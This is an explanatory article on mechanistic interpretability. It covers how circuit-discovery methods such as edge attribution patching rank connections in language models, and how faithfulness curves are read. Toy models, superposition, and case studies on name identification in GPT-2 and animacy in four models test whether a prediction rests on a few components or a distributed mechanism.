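# Whether predictions in language models are carried by few components or spread across circuits

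## Circuits, edge budgets and the error curve

A language model predicts the next word of a text by passing numbers through many small parts that feed into one another. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that studies what those parts do, and one of its recurring questions is whether a given prediction depends on a few of them or on much of the model. To find out, researchers usually keep a small share of the connections between the parts, neutralise the rest, and measure how close the reduced model's prediction is to the original's. They repeat this with larger shares and plot the error against the share kept, which gives an error curve.

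Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, reports the numbers behind one such curve. Elimadi took GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, and trained it on a further billion tokens of web text. The task is to complete a sentence with the correct name out of two. The model has 32,491 connections by the usual count.

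| Connections kept | Share of all connections | Share of task score recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.4% | 0.13 |
| 256 | 0.8% | 0.32 |
| 512 | 1.6% | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 3.1% | 0.87 |
| 2,000 | 6.2% | 0.89 |
| 4,000 | 12.3% | 0.90 |
| 8,000 | 24.6% | 0.91 |
| 16,000 | 49.2% | 0.98 |
| 32,491 | 100% | 1.00 |

About 3% of the connections recover 87% of the score. Recovering the next 11 points takes another 15,000 connections, which brings the total to half of those in the model. The prediction therefore looks concentrated from the top half of the table, but probably not from the bottom half.

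### The model as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each, which researchers call the residual stream. Its two kinds of component are attention heads, which carry information from one token's vector to a later token's, and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons), which transform the vector at a single token. Every component reads from the stream and adds its output back to it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) represents these connections between components as a graph, as most researchers in the field do.

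Components only add to the stream, so each component's input is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) bases its method on this sum. An experimenter can change a single term, the part of component v's input that came from component u, without changing what u sends to other components. That term is called an edge. Components and edges make up the model's computational graph, and a circuit is a subset of them proposed to carry a particular behaviour.

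GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP, for a total of 156 components. Counting the token embeddings and the output scores as well, there are fewer than 12,000 pairs in which one writes to the stream and the other reads from it. The figure of 32,491 edges is higher because each connection into an attention head counts as three edges, one each for the queries and keys, which determine which tokens the head draws on, and one for the values, which determine what it copies from them. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) studies Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small Meta model that has 386,713 edges by the same count. These totals depend on how finely researchers draw the graph.

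### A task with two candidate answers

To find out what a prediction depends on, we have to choose a prediction and a way to score it. The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI), which is also the task used for the table above. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which a competent model continues with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task and explained GPT-2 small's behaviour on it with a circuit of 26 attention heads.

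A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and then converts these scores into probabilities. Performance on IOI is usually measured by the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". The difference is positive when the correct name has the higher logit. Because it changes smoothly as the gap between the two logits grows or shrinks, it can show partial damage that counting correct answers would miss.

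The method also needs a corrupted prompt, which matches the original except that the deciding information has changed. Hanna and colleagues replace the second "John" with a third name such as "Sally". Nothing in the sentence then singles out Mary, so the two logits are roughly equal. Elimadi instead swaps the two names, which should reverse the answer and make the logit difference fall well below zero.

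In both versions the corrupted prompt keeps the form of the clean one. The experiments insert values from the corrupted run into the clean run, and those values should be ones that the component would really produce on some input. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), gives this as the main attraction of the technique. Experiments can also use zeros or averages instead, and the choice can change the result.

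### Scoring the edges

The direct way to find out what an edge does is activation patching. The experimenter runs the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt and stores every component's output both times. Then comes a third run, on the clean prompt again, in which one edge carries its value from the corrupted run and everything else proceeds as normal. The resulting change in the task score m is the edge's effect. Over a set of prompts D, the average effect of edge e is

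$$a_e = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{q \in D}\big[\,m(q \mid e \leftarrow e') - m(q)\,\big]$$

where e ← e′ means that the edge carries its corrupted value.

This takes at least one run of the model for every edge and every prompt, so more than 32,000 runs for a single IOI sentence in GPT-2 small and nearly 387,000 in the Llama model. Most work therefore uses an approximation. Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, made into a procedure for finding circuits, estimates the effect of the edge from u to v as

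$$\hat{a}_{u \to v} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \nabla_v\, m(x)$$

Here z and z′ are u's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts. The gradient is the rate at which the score on the clean prompt x changes as v's input changes. The estimate is the change in u's output times the score's sensitivity to that change. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all edges.

The weak point is that the sensitivity comes from one place only. If the score happens to be flat around the clean prompt, EAP puts the edge's effect near zero even where the full change from clean to corrupted would move the score a good deal. Hanna and colleagues proposed a repair, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over r blends of the two prompts:

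$$\hat{a}_{u \to v} = (z'_u - z_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{r}\sum_{j=1}^{r} \nabla_v\, m\!\left(x' + \tfrac{j}{r}(x - x')\right)$$

In this formula, x and x′ are the prompts' token embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the model's input, because one can blend vectors but not text. Five blends were enough in their tests. Across six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the scores from real patching, and plain EAP's correlation was always lower. EAP-IG also had the best average result among the methods that Mueller and colleagues compared, and Elimadi, Wu and Barez all use it.

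### Keeping k edges and ablating the rest

Once every edge has a score, the experimenter ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k as the circuit, where k is the edge budget. The ranking ignores the sign because some components make the right answer less likely. A circuit without them would perform the task better than the real model does, but it would leave out part of how the model works.

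Some researchers instead build the circuit backwards from the output. At each step they add the strongest edge that leads into a component already in the circuit, so every edge has a route to the prediction. Even then, an edge may start from a component that receives nothing from the rest of the circuit. Such an edge carries only corrupted information, and Hanna and colleagues delete it. On a subject–verb agreement task, these deletions removed every edge from the 100-edge and 200-edge circuits they had chosen by EAP score.

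Next the model runs on the clean prompt with every edge outside the circuit ablated, which in this set-up means that the edge carries its corrupted value. If C is the circuit, component v receives

$$\text{input}_v = \sum_{(u,v) \in C} z_u \;+\; \sum_{(u,v) \notin C} z'_u$$

In this run, z is u's output in the cut-down model, which may differ from its output in the intact model because u's own input may be mostly corrupted. The usefulness of a kept edge therefore depends on which edges upstream of it are also kept. With every edge in C, the formula gives the intact model on the clean prompt, and with none it gives the model on the corrupted prompt. Between these extremes, the edges outside C push the model towards its corrupted output. At k = 1,000 in GPT-2 small, they make up 97% of all edges.

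Those two endpoints supply the scale for faithfulness, the share of the task score that the circuit recovers:

$$F(k) = \frac{m(\text{circuit of } k \text{ edges}) - m(\text{corrupted})}{m(\text{clean}) - m(\text{corrupted})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average logit difference is 3.6 for the intact model, 0.1 for the fully corrupted model, and 2.9 for a circuit of 500 edges. Then F(500) = (2.9 − 0.1) / (3.6 − 0.1) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.80, so the circuit recovers 80% of the logit difference lost to corruption.

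That gives one point of the curve, and to get the next, the experimenter raises k, adds more edges from the same list, and runs the model again. Elimadi did this at 16 sizes between 1 edge and all 32,491, on 200 prompts. Mueller and colleagues prescribe ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to 100%. How steep the curve looks depends partly on the scale of the horizontal axis. Elimadi plots k logarithmically, so the first few hundred edges take up most of the graph's width. On a linear axis, that part of the curve would be a nearly vertical line at the left margin.

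### Two measures of error

The reconstruction error E(k) is how far the circuit's output lies from the full model's. One way to compute it is as the distance from full recovery, E(k) = |1 − F(k)|, which is 0.20 in the invented example. Wu and Barez cap this distance at 1 to keep one extreme value from dominating an average. Mueller and colleagues condense the whole curve into one number, the area between F(k) and the line at 1, and a smaller area means a better method.

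The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities for every token t in the vocabulary:

$$E(k) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{p_k(t)}$$

with p for the intact model and p_k for the circuit. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built their automatic circuit finder, ACDC, around this measure. They found it the simplest and most robust one to optimise across tasks, and it works for any next-token prediction because nobody has to name a right and a wrong answer first.

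A circuit might score perfectly on the first error and poorly on the second if it keeps "Mary" ahead of "John" by exactly the original margin but shifts most of the probability to "the" or "him". Plain EAP also cannot rank edges by KL divergence, as Syed and colleagues point out. On the clean prompt, the unaltered model's divergence from itself is zero, the lowest possible value, so every gradient there is zero. EAP-IG avoids this problem by taking its gradients at blended prompts.

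### Values above 1, below 0, and dips

F(k) can fall outside the range 0 to 1, and it need not rise with k. A circuit that omits edges that work against the right answer can score higher than the full model. In the invented example, a circuit with a logit difference of 3.95 would have F = 1.1 and E = 0.1, since overshooting counts as error just as falling short does. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, interpret a value below 1 as a sign that the circuit lacks task-relevant edges and a value above 1 as a sign that it lacks edges that hinder the task.

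The table from Elimadi starts at 128 edges. Smaller circuits can do much worse than the fully corrupted model, with F at −0.97 for a single edge and −1.08 for 32. Elimadi's likely explanation is that edges are ranked by absolute score, which admits harmful edges along with helpful ones. In a second task, the model must complete a span of years with a year later than the first. The dip there comes at a much larger circuit size, with F falling from 0.94 at 2,000 edges to 0.87 at 4,000 before recovering to 0.97 at 8,000.

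Dips are possible because the effect of corrupting two edges together can differ from the sum of their separate effects, as Wu and Barez stress. An edge that looks helpful when tested alone may therefore do harm when added to the edges already in the circuit.

Their own curves have another problem because each covers a single question, where the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, which is the denominator of F, can be tiny. The score is the probability of the right option minus the average probability of the wrong ones. On one multiple-choice question about marketing, the Llama model scored −0.04 intact and −0.16 corrupted, while a circuit of 5,000 edges scored 0.10, so F was 2.15. Averaging over many prompts of the same kind usually keeps the denominator large enough to avoid this.

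### Sufficient and necessary

A point on the curve tests whether k edges are sufficient to reproduce the behaviour on their own. To test whether they are necessary, the experimenter ablates the circuit, keeps all the other edges (its complement), and calculates F with the same formula, using the complement's score in place of the circuit's. If F drops to about 0, the behaviour depends on the circuit, while if it stays near 1, the model can produce the behaviour without it.

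A set of edges can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient, or the reverse. On subject–verb agreement, Hanna and colleagues found that the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP was essential for high faithfulness, but that edge presumably could not produce agreement alone. If a model contains two separate sets of edges that each produce the behaviour, either one is sufficient and neither is necessary. In their 2025 paper, Hanna and colleagues expect a circuit to be both, but Makou and colleagues note that many published circuits fail strict tests of the two together.

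To rank the edges, the experimenter patches a corrupted value into one edge at a time, which tests whether the model needs that edge while all the others work. The error curve instead tests whether the top k edges are enough when all the others are corrupted. If another part of the model can do an edge's job, that edge can rank low and still be indispensable once the other part is corrupted too.

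### Two readings of the curve

A curve that comes close to full recovery within a small edge budget can be read as a sign that few components carry the prediction, while a slower rise suggests that the information behind it is spread across many.

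## What "few components" and "spread out" can mean

Someone who calls a prediction localised or distributed may be answering any of four questions, and the answers can differ for the same prediction.

| Question | Localised | Distributed |
|---|---|---|
| Size: how small is the smallest sufficient set? | A handful of components reproduces the behaviour | Only a large share of the model does |
| Uniqueness: is that set the only one? | No other small set works | Several different sets work |
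| Necessity: does the behaviour fail without the set? | It fails | The rest of the model can still produce it |
| Coding: how does the model represent one concept? | One unit stands for it | A pattern over many units stands for it, and each unit also serves other concepts |

The error curve mainly gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest sufficient set. If F(k) is close to 1, some set of k edges is sufficient, so the smallest sufficient set has at most k edges. The ranking may have missed a much smaller one. If F(k) approaches 1 slowly, the evidence is weaker, since it shows only that the smaller sets tried so far fail.

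Researchers often write of "the" circuit for a behaviour, which assumes there is only one. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) call this assumption the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis and argue against it. They found two circuits for IOI in GPT-2, of 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both pick the right name every time but share only 4.1% of their combined edges. When they removed only one of the two from the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The model therefore seems to depend on each circuit, even though neither is the only one that can do the task.

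### Six toy models

It is easier to see how the answers come apart in invented models, where we know the mechanism in advance. Suppose that a model has 1,000 components and favours the right answer by 10 logits, and that this margin is 0 when every component is corrupted. The budget k counts components here instead of edges, which keeps the arithmetic short. In the simplest case each component i adds a fixed contribution c_i to the margin, so a circuit C recovers

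$$F(C) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i \in C} c_i$$

Four of the six models below are additive in this way. The copies and the all-or-nothing model are not, because each component's contribution depends on which others are present. Components not listed in a row contribute nothing. Components enter the circuit in order of absolute size, and for now the copies and the ten all-or-nothing components also come before the idle ones.

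| Model | Contents | F(1) | F(2) | F(5) | F(10) | F(100) | F(500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | Two components of 5 logits each | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Even spread | 1,000 components of 0.01 each | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Long tail | 1,000 components, each in proportion to 1/rank | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Copies | Ten components, any one of which supplies the full 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
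| All-or-nothing | Ten components that supply 10 together and nothing otherwise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Push and pull | Five components of +4 and one hundred of −0.1 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 2.00 | 1.95 | 1.05 | 1 |

People usually have two cases in mind, the pair and the even spread. The pair's curve reaches 1 at once, while the even spread's curve is a straight line that reaches 90% of the margin only after 900 components.

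The long tail lies between them. Its largest component contributes 1.34 logits and its smallest about 0.001. The top 10 components give 39% of the margin and the top 100 give 69%, but reaching 90% takes 473. The sum of 1/rank grows roughly as the logarithm of k, the number of components included, so every tenfold increase in k adds about 30 percentage points. The curve therefore looks steep on a linear axis but is close to a straight line on a logarithmic one. It has no natural cutoff, so the number of components needed depends on the threshold chosen.

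Elimadi's IOI curve starts lower than this kind of long tail and rises faster. It is at 0.13 with 0.4% of the edges, where the long tail would be at 0.28, and at 0.73 with 1.6%, where the long tail would be at 0.45. The slow start could be due to harmful edges among the first ones added, as Elimadi suspects, or to edges that work only together.

In the all-or-nothing model, the first nine components recover nothing and the tenth recovers everything, so the error stays flat and then drops to zero. An experimenter who stopped at nine would conclude that the ranking had found no useful components. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gives a small example of how such dependence arises. In its miniature language, "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" is not. Neither "w" nor "i" alone gives any clue to whether a string is a word, but the pair "wi" does. A network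 with one unit per letter and position cannot recognize words by adding up evidence from single letters, so it needs units that respond to combinations.

The circuit in the push-and-pull model can be small or large, depending on how we treat the components that work against the right answer. F passes 1 at the third component, reaches 2 at the fifth, and then falls by 0.01 with each suppressing component until it returns to 1 at the 105th. If the circuit must recover at least 90% of the margin, it needs three components. If F must come within 0.1 of the full model's value and stay there as more components are added, it needs 95. With five components, the error |1 − F| is 1, the same as for the fully corrupted model, even though the circuit gives the right answer twice the full model's margin.

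A set of 23 components can match the margin exactly, with three that push and twenty that pull contributing 12 − 2 = 10. The remaining components contribute 8 − 8 = 0. This set passes perfect tests of sufficiency and necessity, even though it omits two of the model's five strongest components. Any three of those five, combined with any twenty of the hundred that pull, would give the same result.

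### Tests that separate models with similar curves

The pair and the copies both look localised, since one or two components recover the whole margin. But the copies are highly redundant, which the curve doesn't show. To tell such models apart, we have to remove components from an otherwise intact model, or look for a second circuit that excludes the first.

| Model | Margin lost without the top 1 | Without the top 2 | Without the top 10 | A second search finds |
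|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair | 5 | 10 | 10 | Nothing |
| Even spread | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 | Nothing small |
| Long tail | 1.34 | 2.00 | 3.91 | Nothing small |
| Copies | 0 | 0 | 10 | Nine more circuits of one component |
| All-or-nothing | 10 | 10 | 10 | Nothing |
| Push and pull | 4 | 8 | 19.5 | Two more components with F = 0.8 |

Removing the top two components eliminates the pair's margin and leaves the copies' margin unchanged. Removing components also distinguishes the all-or-nothing model from the even spread. Keeping only nine components preserves almost none of the margin in either case, but removing one component eliminates the whole margin in the first and a thousandth of it in the second.

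There is a simple relation behind the removal test. In an additive model every component is either in the circuit C or in its complement, so the two shares must add up:

$$F(C) + F(\bar{C}) = 1$$

Testing the complement therefore gives no new information about an additive model. A sum above 1 suggests redundancy. For example, a circuit made of one copy scores 1, and its complement, with the other nine copies, also scores 1. A sum below 1 suggests that the split has separated components that only work together. If C contains five of the all-or-nothing ten, both halves score 0. A sum of exactly 1 does not prove that a model is additive, because the all-or-nothing model also gives 1 + 0 when all ten components are in the circuit, so checking whether a model is additive takes more than one split.

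Removing pairs of components gives a more local version of the same comparison. Let L_i be the margin lost when component i is removed and L_ij the margin lost when i and j go together. The interaction is

$$I_{ij} = L_{ij} - L_i - L_j$$

and it is 0 for any two components of an additive model. For two members of the all-or-nothing ten it is 10 − 10 − 10 = −10. If a model had exactly two copies, neither would matter alone and both would matter together, so the interaction would be 10 − 0 − 0 = +10. With ten copies, unfortunately, every pair gives 0, and the redundancy shows only when all ten are gone. Nobody can try every group of ten, because 1,000 components contain about 2.6 × 10²³ of them. Even the pairs run to 528 million among the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small.

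Searching for a second circuit takes less computation. The experimenter forbids the components already found, or penalises their reuse as Chen and colleagues do, and searches again. In the copies model this works nine times. In the push-and-pull model it can wrongly suggest redundancy. There, the top two components alone give F = 0.8, and so do another two found by a second search, but removing the first two from the intact model cuts F to 0.2. Each small circuit does well on its own because the suppressing components are absent. In the intact model, it takes nearly all of the positive components to overcome them.

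This resembles what Chen and colleagues observed on IOI, where two circuits each work alone but removing either one makes the model fail. The resemblance does not establish that suppressing edges are the cause in GPT-2, but it does show that a model can need a second circuit even when the first is sufficient on its own.

Redundancy also affects the error curve by changing how components are ranked. One-at-a-time patching gives each of the ten copies a score of zero, the same as the 990 idle components. If ties are broken at random, the first copy ranks about 91st on average, and the curve stays at 0 until that copy is reached. The same model can therefore produce a steep curve or a late jump, depending on the ranking.

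EAP-IG can help only if the copies are still weak in at least one of its blended prompts. Suppose that each copy's output grows in proportion to the clean prompt's share of the blend, and that the margin stops growing at 10. Ten copies together reach that limit a tenth of the way from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. Five evenly spaced blends start a fifth of the way along, so EAP-IG would miss all ten copies.

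### One unit per concept, or a pattern over many

The toy models don't represent what happens inside each component, so they leave the coding question open. Connectionists, who built models of the mind from networks of simple units, debated that question in the 1980s. They disagreed about what a single unit should stand for. Hinton and colleagues call a representation local if the network uses one unit for each entity. In a distributed representation, each entity is a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many entities.

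Paul Smolensky was among those who argued that networks represent concepts as patterns across units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, credit his 1986 work with the point that a network's concepts need not line up with its individual neurons. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) rejects the hypothesis that each unit means roughly what a word means. He argues instead that a concept people use consciously is a complex pattern across units, and that single units stand for something finer. His example is a network that turns English verbs into their past tense. It represents "go" by a large pattern over sound features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

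Hinton and colleagues argue that functions can still have locations in a network with distributed representations. Very different jobs need separate modules, and the distributed patterns lie inside those modules. They describe their representations as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". An attention head or an MLP can be a module in this sense. A circuit of three MLPs is small, but each MLP may still code its concepts as patterns over thousands of neurons.

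One of their simulations shows how the answer changes with scale. The network had 30 input units for letters, 20 middle units and 30 output units for features of meaning, and it learned 20 three-letter words with arbitrary meanings. Each middle unit helped represent many words. After training, the network produced the right meaning 99.9% of the time. Removing one middle unit typically raised the errors slightly for several words, and no single word was lost. In 10,000 such tests the network failed 140 times, and in 83 of those it produced exactly the meaning of another word.

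No direct connections ran from letters to meanings, so everything had to pass through the middle layer. That layer is a necessary circuit of size one if we count it as a single component, but losing any one of its 20 units does little damage.

Hinton and colleagues also describe a way to test which kind of coding a network uses. They added noise to the connections of the middle units, which lowered accuracy from 99.3% to 64.3%, and then retrained the network. Performance improved substantially even on a few words they left out of the retraining. The same connections encode all the words, so repairing them for some words repairs them for others. A network with a separate unit for each word would not improve on the omitted words.

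In a local scheme, where each concept has its own unit, many units can still be active at once because the unit for one concept may pass activity on to the units for related concepts. Counting active units therefore can't establish whether a scheme is local or distributed. For the same reason, counting the components in a circuit can't establish how any of them represents a concept.

Distributed codes have a practical advantage, which Hinton and colleagues worked out for the task of recording where a point lies in a space. If each of n units covers its own small zone and no zones overlap, the accuracy along a line grows only as the k-th root of n, where k is here the number of dimensions. On a plane, 10,000 units distinguish 100 positions in each direction. With large overlapping zones of radius r, the pattern of active units changes whenever the point crosses the boundary of a zone, and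 a line through the space crosses more boundaries when the zones are bigger. The accuracy a then follows

$$a \propto n\,r^{\,k-1}$$

so in six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 32 times as accurate. They call this coarse coding. It fails when many points are present at once, since each zone then contains several of them and the active units no longer show which combination is there. Coarse coding pays only if the things to be represented are sparse, meaning that few of them occur together.

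### Superposition

Sparsity has the same role in the modern account. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, defines superposition as the representation of more features than a network has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, which the network represents as a direction in its activation space. A space of N dimensions has at most N directions at right angles to one another, so if the network represents more than N features, some of their directions must overlap.

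Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in very small networks. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) writes the model as

$$x = Wf, \qquad f' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top x + b)$$

where f lists the values of M features, W squeezes them into N dimensions, and f′ is the network's attempt to read them back. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

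A network can represent three features in two dimensions by placing their directions 120 degrees apart, with b = 0. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so all three values are recovered exactly. If the first two features are both active with value 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and both features are recovered at half their value. If each feature is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together about a hundred times less often than one is active alone, so the network can represent the extra feature with a small average error.

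Packing in more features makes the readings less accurate. Five evenly spaced directions on a plane lie 72 degrees apart, and an active feature produces a false reading of 0.31 in each of its two neighbours. A bias of −0.31 removes these false readings but also shrinks the true reading from 1 to 0.69.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks that arranged features in triangles, pentagons and similar figures, and that moved into superposition abruptly. They say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, recovering every combination of active features with a single linear map requires a width nearly quadratic in the number of active features.

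Superposition matters for the error curve because the curve depends on what counts as a component. Suppose a concept is a direction with equal weight on 1,000 neurons, and its presence adds 10 logits to the margin. If the components are neurons, each contributes 0.01 logits and the curve is the straight line of the even spread. If the component is the direction itself, F(1) = 1, even though the computation is the same. A straight line can also come from a purely local code, if a prediction draws on 1,000 neurons that each have their own single meaning and contribute a little.

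The choice of unit greatly affects how small a circuit appears to be. For subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found circuits about 100 times smaller when they counted neurons inside the MLPs than when they counted the coordinates of the MLPs' outputs.

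## The case that a steep curve shows a localised mechanism

The argument from a steep curve to a localised mechanism has four premises:

1. A small set of edges reproduces the task score.
2. Ablation removed the task information from all the other edges.
3. The task score captures the behaviour that we want to explain.
4. If a set of edges is sufficient in isolation, the intact model uses that set.

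If all four are true, it seems to follow that few components carry the prediction.

An error curve measures only how many edges it takes to reproduce the score. The experimenter chooses the corrupted prompts and the score before drawing the curve, so a poor choice of either distorts every point in a way that can't be detected from the curve. Every point except the last also comes from a model with some of its edges ablated. The curve therefore contains almost no evidence about what the intact model uses.

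The field's vocabulary makes this gap easy to miss. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit research, defines a circuit as "the small mechanism the model actually uses". Under that definition, anyone who calls a set of edges a circuit has already claimed that the model uses it.

### The indirect-object circuit

The standard example of a localised mechanism is the IOI circuit, which Wang and colleagues found by hand and not from an error curve. They first corrupted each head's direct path to the logits and noted which heads changed the logit difference most. Then they looked for the heads that influence those heads, and so on back towards the input.

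The main heads carry out a three-step algorithm. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads use this information to keep later heads from attending to "John". Name mover heads then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output. Other heads include two that lower the right answer's score and eight backups that normally do not copy the name but start to do so when the name movers are disabled.

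Wang and colleagues tested the circuit in three ways. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average over sentences that contain three unrelated names. The circuit's logit difference came within 0.46 of the full model's 3.56, so it recovered 87%. However, they left all the MLPs intact. Removing every MLP after the first made the model unable to do the task, so it needs more than the 26 heads.

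The completeness test asks whether the circuit and the full model respond alike when both lose the same heads. For every subset K of the circuit C, the difference

$$\big|\,m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K)\,\big|$$

should be small, where M is the full model and m is the average logit difference. If a model has two parallel circuits and we have found only one, removing that one leaves an empty circuit but a working model, so the difference is large. It was small when Wang and colleagues removed random subsets or whole classes of heads. But when they chose the heads one by one to make the difference as large as possible, it reached 3.09 logits, nearly the whole of the model's original score.

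To test minimality, they looked for a situation in which each individual head mattered, removing some of the others first if necessary. Every head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also built a smaller circuit without the backups and the two opposing heads, and it was about as faithful as the full one. Faithfulness alone would have given them no reason to add the missing heads. They found the difference between the circuits by removing random sets or whole classes of heads, after which the smaller circuit performed much worse than the model.

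Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that Wang and colleagues define the circuit by its edges but ablated whole heads. A head in the circuit could therefore still receive input through edges outside it, which Makou and colleagues warn can make a circuit look better than it is. But in one edge-level test, reported in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the circuit with 963 edges, about 3% of the usual total, and it gave the same answer as GPT-2 on 99% of new prompts.

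Whether IOI produces a steep curve depends on how the edges are ranked. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), plain EAP found circuits with 5% of GPT-2's edges, and their faithfulness was at most 0.42 on any variant of the task, including the variants used to find them. Elimadi reached 0.87 with 3% of the edges using EAP-IG, although the two experiments probably differ in other ways.

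### Animacy in four models

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) combined an error curve with random controls and removal tests. It studied whether a model predicts a person or an inanimate cause at the end of a passive sentence. "The victim was examined by the" should end with a person, such as a doctor, while "The victim was blinded by the" should end with an inanimate cause, such as a flash. The two prompts differ only in the verb, and either can serve as the corrupted version of the other.

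GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, suggested the nouns and verbs, and the researchers checked them by hand. After they filtered the sentences for plausibility and for words that form a single token, 9,532 pairs remained. No single noun is the right answer, so they scored each prompt x by comparing the average logits of two large sets:

$$m(x) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\text{logit}(a \mid x) - \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\text{logit}(i \mid x)$$

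The set A contains between 401 and 450 nouns for people, depending on the model, and the set I contains a similar number of nouns for inanimate things. A model passes a pair if m is positive for the first prompt and negative for the second. Guessing would pass 25% of pairs, and the four models passed between 45% and 50%. Punzo and colleagues dropped the failed pairs, so their circuits explain only the models' successes.

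For each model, they ranked the edges with EAP-IG on 500 pairs and tested the circuits on about 4,000 others. They raised the edge budget from 30 until faithfulness reached 0.85. They counted the query, key and value edges between two components as one connection, so their budgets are smaller than they would be under the usual count.

| | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
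| Connections in the circuit | 1,342 | 16,806 | 4,992 | 12,017 |
| Faithfulness of the circuit | 0.862 | 0.921 | 0.879 | 0.856 |
| Lead over random sets of equal size | 0.876 | 0.935 | 0.879 | 0.856 |
| Faithfulness of the model without the top 20 connections | 0.014 | 0.031 | 0.056 | 0.015 |
| Same, without the most damaging other 20 | 0.712 | 0.741 | 0.696 | 0.583 |
| Best circuit in a second search without the top 20 | 0.024 | 0.033 | 0.056 | 0.016 |

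The random sets matched the circuits in size and, where possible, in the layers and types of their edges. Each circuit beat them by at least its own score, so the random sets recovered nothing. The rankings were also stable, as three searches on different samples of pairs gave circuits that shared 80% to 100% of their combined edges.

This measure may overstate the circuits' sufficiency, though. Punzo and colleagues describe running the corrupted prompt and restoring clean values on the circuit's edges. Miller and colleagues point out that this lets clean information leak out of the circuit, since a component with a restored input can pass that information on through edges outside the circuit. But the random sets had the same advantage, so the leak can't explain the gap between them and the circuits.

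Removing the top 20 connections almost eliminated the models' preference. To check whether other groups of 20 would have the same effect, Punzo and colleagues removed successive groups from ranks 21 to 200, then 100 random samples from that range. Faithfulness never fell below 0.58. They then repeated the whole search without the top 20 and found no circuit with faithfulness above 0.06. When they excluded the entire original circuit instead, the best result was below 0.001.

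This is good evidence that the models rely on those 20 connections, but much weaker evidence that the computation is localised. The clean and corrupted prompts differ in one verb, and information about that verb has to enter the model somewhere. One of the highest-ranked connections runs from the token embeddings to the first MLP, which Hanna and colleagues also found essential for subject–verb agreement. Corrupting this connection probably has much the same effect as giving most of the model the other verb, so even a computation spread evenly over all the later layers would fail.

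The second search has the same limitation. Its best scores nearly match those of the models that had lost only the top 20 connections, which suggests that it found little beyond what remained after the removal. If several circuits received their information through those 20 connections, removing them would disable all the circuits, and the search would wrongly indicate that there had been only one.

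The sizes of the circuits also make it hard to say that few components carry the prediction. Qwen's circuit has 1.74% of the model's edges, but the others have between 7% and 13%. By the usual count, the GPT-2 circuit has about 3,100 edges, roughly three times as many as Elimadi needed for a similar score on IOI. The GPT-2 circuit also includes 109 of the model's 158 nodes, counting the embeddings and the output. Punzo and colleagues describe the circuits as less localised than the one for IOI, and they don't claim to have found the only circuit for animacy.

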